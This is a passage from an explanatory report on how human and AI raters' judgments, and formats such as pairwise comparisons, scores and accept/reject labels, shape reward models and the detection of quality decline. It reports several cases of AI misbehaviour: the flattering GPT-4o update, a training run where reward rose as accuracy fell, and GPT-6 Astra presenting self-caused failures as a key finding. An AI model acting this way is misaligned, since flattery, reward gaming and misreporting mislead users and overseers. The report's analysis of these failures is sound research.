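Comparisons vary from one sitting to the next. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between stored chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would agree with themselves at that rate (0.8² + 0.2² = 68%). Slight preferences were less consistent than strong ones, and the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. This variation is noise, though, and needn't favour one type of answer over time.

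A shift in what people value would change verdicts systematically. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) shows how large that shift could be. It uses about 115,000 Arena votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much voters value accuracy and various features of style. Accuracy matters most. If a language model scores one answer 7 out of 10 for accuracy and an otherwise identical answer 3, an average voter who picks a winner chooses the first 73% of the time.

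Users are much more divided on style. For an average voter, an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the answer without it. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the average taste for tables is only about a fifth of its standard deviation across users, so a fairly small shift in the population's taste could reverse the average verdict. The preference for longer answers is harder to reverse because its average is larger than its standard deviation.

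These figures show how a preference could reverse, but not that any has. Fradkin and colleagues combined the two summers instead of comparing them. They also note that they cannot distinguish lasting differences between users from changes in one user's tastes, because they treated each vote as independent.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. When a user voted after a single question, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into 57 to 43. After longer conversations, the advantage was only 7%, or about 52 to 48. Users decide whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have differed from the start, so the smaller advantage doesn't establish that people become less impressed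 by bold text as they read more.

The French data also show roughly how much reweighting could change a ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and one fell by 48. Rankings might change about this much if voters stopped caring about presentation altogether, although the adjustment may also remove some real quality, because better models may present their answers better. A gradual change in taste would probably have a smaller effect.

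Flattery can influence comparisons too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference data which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's own views. But again, this finding doesn't show whether the influence grows or shrinks as people gain experience.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to observing changing preferences directly. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and tried to build a relationship, while others were cold and formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

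In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A general rise in standards would have pushed both down. Ratings of helpfulness stayed stable, so the change was specific to how enjoyable the conversations were. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such warmth in the long run.

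This is good evidence that the relative appeal of two chatbots can change with experience, but not that a side-by-side choice would change, because each participant used only one version. Those with a warm chatbot may have come to expect warmth and given it less credit, while those with a cold one learned to expect less. This change in standards alone would shrink the difference between the groups, and everybody might still choose the warm chatbot if they saw both. The stable helpfulness ratings don't rule this out, because the warm and cold versions were about equally helpful overall, so there was no difference to shrink.

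Experience can change people's actual choices. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. The researchers acknowledge that the effect may have been brief, since people chose immediately afterwards. Choosing whom to confide in is also quite different from choosing between two answers on a screen.

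### Recalibration or reweighting

For the general quality of chatbot answers, the evidence suggests that recalibration, perhaps mixed with closer reading, was the larger change. The 2024 Arena votes are the strongest evidence for this. Even if lost comparisons hid a four-point fall in the stronger model's share, that fall would be much smaller than the 14-point rise in rejections. The Duke results agree, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

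The case against reweighting is weaker, because the Arena test would miss changes in taste that help some strong models and hurt others. In studies of warmth and emotional support, people's reactions changed within weeks, or even after a single conversation. Comparisons of correct and incorrect answers are therefore likely to have the same result a year later, but comparisons of warm and plain answers may not.

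## Which format gives the better training signal?

A steady verdict can still contain too little information to be of much use for training. Picking the better of two outputs has only two possible results, so it provides at most one bit. A score out of five can provide up to 2.3 bits, and a score out of a hundred up to 6.6. A comparison often provides less than one bit because its result is partly predictable. If one output wins 98% of the time, each verdict provides about 0.14 bits on average. But much of the information in a score may be noise, so the better format depends on how noisy each one is.

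### A small clean signal or a large noisy one

Scores can be used to rank outputs, so asking raters only for comparisons seems wasteful. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They set seven tasks and recruited 100 workers for each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the age of a person in a photograph, while others chose which of two items had the larger value. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets, treating each tie as half an error.

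| Task | Errors, direct comparisons | Errors, converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
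| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so for these two tasks the figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in every task. The argument for scores fails here because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one in their heads. Someone may know which of two pairs of cities is further apart without knowing either distance. Comparisons were also faster, although workers who saw the items in pairs may have had fewer answers to give.

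Ranking items correctly is easier than estimating how far apart they are. Shah and colleagues used five workers' answers to estimate the true quantities and measured the squared error on a common scale. For city distances, the error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where 40% of comparisons were wrong, the two methods did about equally well (0.36 with comparisons and 0.35 with scores).

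They also proved a general result. With *d* items and *n* judgments, the squared error per item that even the best method can't avoid in the worst case is

- for scores, *dσ*c²/*n*
- for comparisons, between 0.0008*κ* · *dσ*o²/*n* and (5/*κ*²) · *dσ*o²/*n*

Here *σ*c and *σ*o are the standard deviations of the noise in scores and comparisons. The number *κ* is at most 0.25, and it shrinks as the items spread further apart relative to the noise. Because *d* and *n* enter both formulas in the same way, collecting more judgments doesn't change which format is better. A later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), likewise concludes that only the noise levels and the range of quality matter. The two limits for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how much less noisy comparisons have to be to be the better format. Shah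 and colleagues recommend a small trial of both formats on items whose true values are known.

Suppose two outputs are nearly equal in quality, raters' perceptions of each have a standard deviation of 1, and raters read each output 100 times. If they score the output at each reading, the estimated quality gap has a variance of 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.020. If they instead read the outputs in pairs and pick the better one, the estimate from their 100 choices has a variance of about 0.031, assuming the developer knows how noisy the choices are. The second variance is π/2 times the first, so picking a winner discards just over a third of the information about the gap.

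Side-by-side judgment can make up for this loss by removing noise. In the earlier illustration of Thurstone's law, a rater's mood caused half of the variance in each perception, and that half cancelled out of the comparison. If the same happened here, the variance for comparisons would fall to 0.016, while the variance for scores from separate occasions would stay at 0.020.

### What drift adds to the noise

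Shah and colleagues mention that an evaluator's bias can vary over time, but their model treats the errors in different scores as independent, so they average out. A rise in standards that most raters share does not. In the earlier worked example, raters' standard rose by 0.6 in a year, and over the same year the developer replaced output A with output C, which was 0.6 better. With 100 scores for A from the first year and 100 for C from the second, the two averages should come out about equal. The expected squared error in the estimated gap is

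0.6² + 0.020 = 0.38

Collecting more scores would reduce only the 0.020 portion of their expected squared error. A hundred direct comparisons between A and C would have an expected squared error of about 0.034, less than a tenth of the scores' total. Without drift, the scores would have been more accurate than the comparisons.

Drift does far less harm if raters see old and new outputs in random order throughout the year. Old and new outputs then both get some lenient scores and some severe ones, so if the raters' standard rises steadily by 0.6, the variance of a score grows only from 1 to 1.03. The error is serious when raters' standards shift together at the same time as the outputs change, which tends to happen when a system is improving. A reward model trained on the scores for A and C would learn to give no reward for whatever makes C better.

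A developer who wants to keep using absolute scores can have each rater score all the answers to a prompt in one sitting, then train only on the differences between those scores. These differences work like comparisons that also record how much better the rater found one answer than another.

### The same judges in both formats

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Five specialists scored each painting from 1 to 5, using reference paintings that showed what each score meant. After a two-day break, the specialists compared the same paintings in pairs.

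The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The specialists had made far more comparisons than scores, but Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still produced more agreement when the numbers were equal. All five specialists agreed on 42% of pairs when comparing directly, and on 29% when their scores were converted into verdicts on the same pairs. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception and smallest for colour, so comparisons seem to help most when the criterion is vague. Familiarity may also have raised agreement on the comparisons a little, since the specialists already knew the paintings by then.

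The specialists took about 108 hours to make the 45,900 comparisons that produced this extra agreement, and about 7 hours to give 3,750 scores. A ranking based on one specialist's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the full panel's ranking, while one specialist's scores reached 0.79. But three specialists' scores reached 0.91, in about a fifth of the time one specialist spent comparing. Each format was checked against its own panel's ranking, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a developer with a fixed budget might do better to hire more people and ask them for scores.

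The amount of rating work depends heavily on how many pairs the developer chooses. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) points out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, but that if each item is compared with a fixed number of others, the total grows only in proportion to the number of items. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs, and a pilot with an AI judge suggested that the ranking would have stabilised with fewer.

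In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared three formats in which professional translators working for Google judged machine translations. In the absolute format, a translator marked the type and severity of each error in one translation at a time, and a formula turned the marks into a score. In the second format, the translator marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, which was quicker, the translator only chose the better translation and indicated whether it was much better. The same three translators judged each text in all three formats.

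| Format | Agreement, Chinese–English | Agreement, English–German | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, marking errors | 0.22 | 0.23 | baseline |
| Two translations, marking errors | 0.25 | 0.36 | about 20% more |
| Two translations, choosing the better | 0.24 | 0.24 | about 60% less |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Choosing the better translation hardly raised agreement, but it saved a lot of time. Marking errors with both translations in view gave the larger gain, at least for German. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time when they read the translations separately and 68% of the time when they read them side by side. The number of serious accuracy errors they marked in that language pair was also 43%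 higher side by side. Seeing two outputs together may make people read more closely.

However, Song and colleagues collected the single-translation judgments in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024. The translators had more experience by then, and perhaps different standards. Their consistency also rose from 27% to 47% for pairs of translations they had not seen together. Song and colleagues suggest that the side-by-side work had sharpened the translators' sense of what counts as an error, but another year of practice could have done the same. Serious accuracy errors rose by only 3% in the English–German translations, which makes it less likely that the translators had become stricter overall.

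The format mattered little for ranking whole systems. All three formats gave the same winner in each of the five Chinese–English pairs. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) found in computational experiments that overall scores ranked language models more reliably than comparisons did, and that comparisons needed more data when ties were frequent. Its scores came from standard benchmark metrics, though, which don't become stricter with experience the way raters can.

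A smaller experiment with image captions shows how easily a test can favour comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions described images. Two raters agreed 85% of the time when their scores were converted into comparisons. When they compared captions directly, they agreed 95% of the time for captions of different images and 90% for captions of the same image. Comparisons took 9.5 seconds each, against 10.2 for scores. But each task had only ten questions, the tasks used different captions, and many of the comparisons were easy. In the cross-image pairs, the better caption was ahead by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale.

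### Reward models trained on each format

Agreement between raters matters for training only if it leads to a better reward model. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise verdicts on the same chatbot answers. The scores implied a different verdict from the direct one in 58% of 500 human comparisons, counting a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. Even within the pairwise format, a fourth person's verdict matched that of three others only 63% of the time, so much of the 58% could be ordinary noise.

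Bansal and colleagues then trained a reward model on each format, using judgments from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. Each reward model picked the best of several answers, and people judged the picks. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate against a reference by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by score, the gains were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one. Which training format looked better therefore depended on how people judged the answers, though a one-point difference is very small.

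*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) matched the training data more carefully and used human judgments. Annotators scored each of two responses to a prompt, then chose the better one and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so the comparisons captured differences that a five-point scale missed. The researchers trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

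| Training signal | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0% |
| Winner only | 91.5% |
| Winner, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then winner only | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then weighted winner | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to the strength of the preference. In the earlier example, where the reward model put the winner 0.5 ahead, the loss would rise from 0.47 to 1.42 if the annotator had called the winner "much better", and training would push the two rewards apart harder. This weighting recovered most of the accuracy lost by recording only the winner, as we would expect if that loses useful information. With a test of this size, chance could move a result by half a point or more, so the difference between 93.0% and 92.7% is too small to be meaningful, and even the combined method's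 lead is modest.

RewardBench checks only whether a reward model gives the better response the higher number. If reward models do better on tests that match their training format, as Bansal and colleagues' results suggest, those trained on comparisons should have had an advantage, but those trained on scores did as well. However, Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both responses when scoring them, so the scores were already partly comparative. A change in an annotator's strictness would also have affected both responses in a pair. The result is therefore weaker support for scoring outputs one at a time, months apart.

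Reward models can also output comparisons instead of only learning from them. Wang and colleagues trained models to read two responses and name the better one, with or without an explanation. None exceeded 90.0%, and every model that scored the responses separately did better. The researchers suspect the comparison task is harder to learn because the model must in effect score both responses and then compare the scores.

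More recent experiments also suggest that a network loses little when it learns only from order. Minni and colleagues trained one model on average human ratings of captions and another on an equal number of comparisons. The models' rank correlations with human ratings were 0.811 and 0.800, respectively. However, the researchers derived each comparison from the captions' average ratings. These labels are less noisy than one person's choices, so the experiment isolates the effect of discarding the size of the difference between ratings but leaves out the noise in real comparisons.

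Zhao and colleagues found a larger difference with an AI judge. They had an 8-billion-parameter vision model label about 3,000 paintings, trained the same model on those labels, and measured how well its rankings correlated with the specialists'. The correlation rose from 0.504 before training to 0.557 with the model's own scores as labels, 0.628 with majority votes from its comparisons, and 0.709 with comparisons converted into scores on a common scale. The last method also gave less weight to close pairs, and without that step its correlation was 0.660. The specialists' ranking came mainly from comparisons too, which might have favoured comparison-based labels, but the order of the three methods stayed the same when they were tested against the specialists' scores alone.

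When all the items are good, an AI judge that scores each one separately tends to give them similar scores. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes this problem with carefully selected training documents. Its procedure instead compares each document with seven others, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts, and divides the results into five quality labels. The top 15% of documents always get the top label, however good or bad the collection is, so the labels give only a ranking even though they look like scores.

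Another option is to change the reward model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models. In Bradley–Terry, each response has a fixed quality and all the randomness is in the comparison. A model that gives each response a range of possible qualities could in principle separate a small difference from an uncertain one. This could keep a wider gap in quality from being inferred when a rater has only become more careful.

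### When comparisons are easier to fool

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against comparisons. The researchers recorded which of two chatbot answers an AI judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more flattering, without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. In direct comparisons, the judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When it scored the answers separately, the rewritten answer overtook the other only 9% of the time. The figures were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and for all four judges, which were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

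A judge that hardly distinguishes between answers would also have a low flip rate, so the 9% alone doesn't prove that scores are better. A second test makes that explanation less likely. Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts that each included three formatting instructions a program could check, such as the number of paragraphs. One answer followed all three and another broke at least one. Judges usually identified the better answer in both formats, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons but stayed about the same for scores.

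Judges also assessed pairs in which both answers followed every instruction and only the tone differed. They gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. If two answers are equally good on the criterion that matters, a judge who has to compare them may look for some other difference. RLHF could make this worse by rewarding whichever answer wins, so a language model could learn to sound confident instead of following instructions.

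No people took part in these experiments, and the human evidence is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found some cases in which people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred the more accurate answer in a direct comparison, the opposite of what the AI judges did. The Google translators marked more serious accuracy errors in Chinese–English translations when they saw two side by side. But Arena voters prefer answers with tables, and users of the French site favour bold text, so presentation influences people too. People probably resist a confident tone best when they can check the facts, and many raters lack the time or knowledge to do so. For AI judges with a clear criterion, such as whether an answer follows instructions, separate scores seem safer than comparisons.

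Tripathi and colleagues changed the outputs but not the judges, so the flips are not an example of drift. Their result shows that comparisons can be biased, but a biased judge can still be consistent over time. A judge who always prefers the more assertive answer, for example, would give the same verdict next year.

### Agreement does not show steadiness

Studies of agreement between raters also don't show whether the raters' standards have changed. Suppose all five specialists on a panel became stricter and gave every painting one point less. They would still rank the paintings in the same order and agree as well as before. A group could also agree unanimously that a warm answer beats a plain one, and a year later agree unanimously that the plain one is better.

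In most of these experiments, raters' standards had little chance to move. The Mechanical Turk workers and the caption raters answered a short set of questions once. The painting specialists had a two-day break between formats but did not repeat either one later. Wang and colleagues' annotators scored and compared the responses in the same task, and Bansal and colleagues did not repeat their measurements after raters had gained experience. The translators had time to change between 2023 and 2024, but they used one format in the first year and the others in the second, so we can't separate the effect of format from that of time.

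The evidence for the advantage of comparisons under drift therefore comes from the calculation above and the Arena votes, not from a reward model trained on data from both before and after a change in standards. To test the advantage directly, a developer could have the same people score and compare overlapping sets of outputs on two dates a year apart, then train one reward model on each format. Programming tasks would suit this test because the developer could run the code to check which reward model had learned to prefer working programs.

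## Can comparisons reveal that every output has become poor?

A reward model that has learned to prefer working programs can pick the best of eight candidates even if none of them runs, so its pick doesn't show whether the program works. Win rates have the same limitation. In the earlier illustration of Thurstone's law, if a bad update lowers the values of outputs A and B by 2 each, the difference between them stays the same, and so does A's win rate against B.

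| | Scale values of A and B | A's win rate against B | Acceptance rates, standard 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.5 and 0 | 64% | 69% and 50% |
| After the update | −1.5 and −2 | 64% | 7% and 2% |

The rater now rejects nearly everything, but she chooses between A and B exactly as before. A developer who saw only those choices would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Comparisons with an earlier version

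Comparisons can reveal that every current output has become worse if someone keeps outputs from before the update and has a rater compare them with new ones. The new A is 2 below the old A, so it would win only about 8% of the time. Training data drawn only from the model's current outputs contain no pairs of old and new outputs.

A slow decline is easier to miss. Suppose each of twenty updates lowers quality by 0.1, and the developer compares each version with the previous one 500 times. The newer version should win about 47% of the comparisons, but chance alone can move that result by two or three points, so the developer might well approve every update. Yet the last version would win only 8% of comparisons with the original. The developer could also detect the decline by adding up the twenty small losses.

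Even comparing an output with an earlier version shows only how its value changed. If an update raises the value from −2 to −1.5, the new output beats the old one 64% of the time, but the rater still rejects it 93% of the time.

### Rewarding the best of a bad group

Training can lose the level even when the rewards contain it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has become the usual way to train language models on mathematics and programming, as Garg, Zhang and colleagues explain in *CoRPO* (2025). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, typically 4 to 16, and a program or a judge gives each one a reward. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages:

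advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO in effect turns absolute scores into a comparison within each group. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If four answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same advantages, so GRPO reinforces the answer worth 0.3 just as strongly as the one worth 0.9. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 would also give the same advantages, even though the differences between them are a tenth as large.

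Reinforcing the least bad answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model that starts out poor has to learn from poor answers, and making the least bad one more likely raises the average reward. In theory, subtracting the same fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average direction of training. Garg and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that this number, called the baseline, mainly controls how aggressive the updates are.

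Their objection concerns tasks on which an answer is either right or wrong but a judge gives graded marks. If negative marks mean "wrong" and four answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1, the average is −1.75, so training reinforces the last answer, which is wrong but 0.75 above average. Garg and colleagues propose setting the baseline to the group average or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher. With a threshold of 0, all four answers fall below the baseline and become less likely. The probability they lose goes to answers that the model did not write this time, some of which may be right. Once the group average passes the threshold, the method works like ordinary GRPO again, comparing good answers with one another.

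Garg and colleagues tested the change on an 8-billion-parameter model trained to judge whether solutions were correct. Their method outperformed GRPO on mathematics when the model was trained on programming, and on programming when it was trained on mathematics. This is some evidence that a level signal improves training where correctness is objective. But the method needs a threshold, and Garg and colleagues concede that there is no settled way to choose one when the judge's marks are poorly calibrated. Choosing a threshold is even harder with a reward model trained only on comparisons, because its zero point can differ from prompt to prompt.

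When the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO can't reinforce a wrong answer, but it learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is

√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

for *k* right answers out of *G*. With eight answers, this is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if either one or seven are right. It is zero if all eight are right, and also if all eight are wrong. The paper calculates from published training records that 44% of groups of eight produce no update. In such a group, total failure has the same effect on training as complete success.

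### What the average reward can show

The developer can still record each group's average reward before GRPO subtracts it. In the example above, the recorded average would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. If the reward comes from a program that checks answers, the average is the share of correct answers, which measures the level directly for those prompts.

If the reward comes from a model trained on comparisons, an average of 0.2 has no absolute meaning. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is still a warning, as long as the prompts and the reward model stayed the same. If the developer retrained the reward model, its offsets may have changed, so the two averages may no longer be on the same scale.

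The average can also rise while the outputs get worse. Training reinforces whatever earns a high reward, including outputs that the reward model or checking program overrates. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, mentions a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The guide deals with rewards from programs, which are absolute, so absolute rewards alone don't prevent the problem. When the reward rises and test results fall, Verma advises developers to check the components of the reward and audit the model's behaviour. Although a falling average is good evidence of trouble, developers still need to check the outputs separately when the average rises.

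### Training on accept/reject verdicts

Another way to keep information about absolute quality is to train directly on verdicts about single answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that does this, in 2024. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

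KTO starts from a ratio: how likely the model now is to write an answer, divided by how likely the original model was to write it. The logarithm of this ratio is *r*. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which builds on KTO to train models that write programs, gives the value of an answer as

- *λ*_D · *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*)) if the answer is desirable
- *λ*_U · *σ*(*β*(*z* − *r*)) if it is undesirable

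*σ* is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and *β* sets how sharply the value responds to *r*. The reference point *z* estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the original. The weights *λ*_D and *λ*_U let the developer count acceptances and rejections differently. The loss is the weight minus the value.

Suppose both weights and *β* are 1, *z* is 0.2, and the model has become 1.65 times as likely to write an answer, which makes *r* 0.5. If the rater accepted the answer, its value is *σ*(0.3) = 0.57 and the loss is 0.43, which training reduces by making the answer more likely. If she rejected it, the value is 0.43 and the loss is 0.57, and training makes the answer less likely. When she rejects both answers to a prompt, KTO makes both less likely, whereas from a comparison the developer would have learned only which of the two to favour.

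The reference point *z* depends only on the model's probabilities, not on how good the answers are. Information about the level of quality comes only from the labels, which depend on the rater's standard. In the worked example with a rising standard, KTO would mostly raise the probability of the unchanged output A with the first year's labels and mostly lower it with the second year's, when the rater accepted A less than half the time. Labels from automatic tests, which developers can often use for code, don't depend on a rater's standard in this way.

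Accept/reject training can still preserve the ordering of answers. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a later method, Binary Classifier Optimization, which trains the model to score accepted answers above zero and rejected ones below it. Its loss is an upper bound on the loss used in direct preference optimization. Intuitively, if an accepted answer is far above zero and a rejected one is far below, the two must also be far apart in the right order. The reverse doesn't hold, because two answers can be far apart and both below zero.

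Researchers are still using and extending these methods in 2026, mainly because the data are easy to get. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response, with no second response to pair it with. *ToolRec* (2026) uses KTO to train assistants on phones and other devices to suggest queries. According to *SLIME* (2026), KTO can match or exceed methods that train on pairs and copes with data in which rejections far outnumber acceptances.

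*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) objects that KTO relies on a specific theory of human preference, which may be wrong, and proposes a method that learns from single-answer labels without assuming one. Accept/reject objectives are an established alternative, but comparisons remain the common practice in Lambert's account.

### A decline that users liked

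The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that comparing a model with its previous version can also fail. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the update, and most of OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

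OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and the company trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers were model designers who knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery. Early usage and feedback made the problem clear within two days of the full launch.

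This was only partly a failure of comparisons. The A/B test also included absolute verdicts, and OpenAI thinks that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made the flattery worse. Asking the same users whether each answer was acceptable would probably not have helped, since they liked the answers. The problem was that they gave too little weight to honesty or didn't notice that it was missing. In either format, raters can report a decline only in qualities they notice and care about. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

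### Six models below the standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported that none of six models met this standard on any task. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, which is based on benchmark results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. Even an accurate ranking of the six models could not have shown that they all fell short of the standard.

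*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, in which Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures in its report as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who compared this report with a worse one could reasonably have preferred it.

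Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step. Its decision depended on whether the charts were good enough, which a ranking of the models would not have shown.

The result still depends on whose standard the developer uses. In the November round, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre, but not the level it expects of an employee. Epoch's graders could also become more demanding as models improve. A written list of requirements limits how much their standard can change, but graders still have to judge whether a chart is clear.

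The Remote Labor Index is a similar measure for freelance work. Its evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project, and count how often the agent's is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The models would have ranked in the same order if all three of the Center's figures had been ten times smaller. The index can show how good the agents' work is, as well as how they rank, because it compares their work with work that a client would accept.

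### When the alarm moves

Asking raters whether each output is acceptable, and raising an alarm when too many say no, could miss a large change in quality. Chatbot Arena voters, who could choose "both are bad", rejected both answers 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% of the time in August 2024, although the later models were rated much higher. Chen and colleagues calculate that the average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against the average model of May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Four-fifths of the models that voters met in August 2024 had higher ratings than any model on the site in May 2023.

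The August figure is unusually high. Between those dates the monthly share fell as low as 13.8%, and it jumped in the last week of the data as traffic surged. These overall shares also aren't adjusted for prompts, which may have become harder. But even the lowest month's share would be a modest improvement for models that had become so much better. Voters who judged unchanged pairs of models became harsher over the same period, which probably offset much of the progress.

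The ratings that show the progress make almost no use of the rejections. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, like an ordinary tie, so two terrible answers affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones. When they left out ties and rejections, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the old ones. How these votes are counted therefore hardly matters for the ranking, but the ratings alone don't show how often voters found both answers unacceptable.

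An alarm based on acceptance can go wrong in three ways. In each row of this table, the old output has a value of 0.5 and the rater's standard starts at 0.

| Change over the year | Acceptance before | Acceptance after | New output's win rate against the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output improves by 0.6, standard rises by 0.6 | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Output stays the same, standard rises by 0.6 | 69% | 46% | 50% |
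| Output worsens by 0.6, standard falls by 0.6 | 69% | 69% | 34% |

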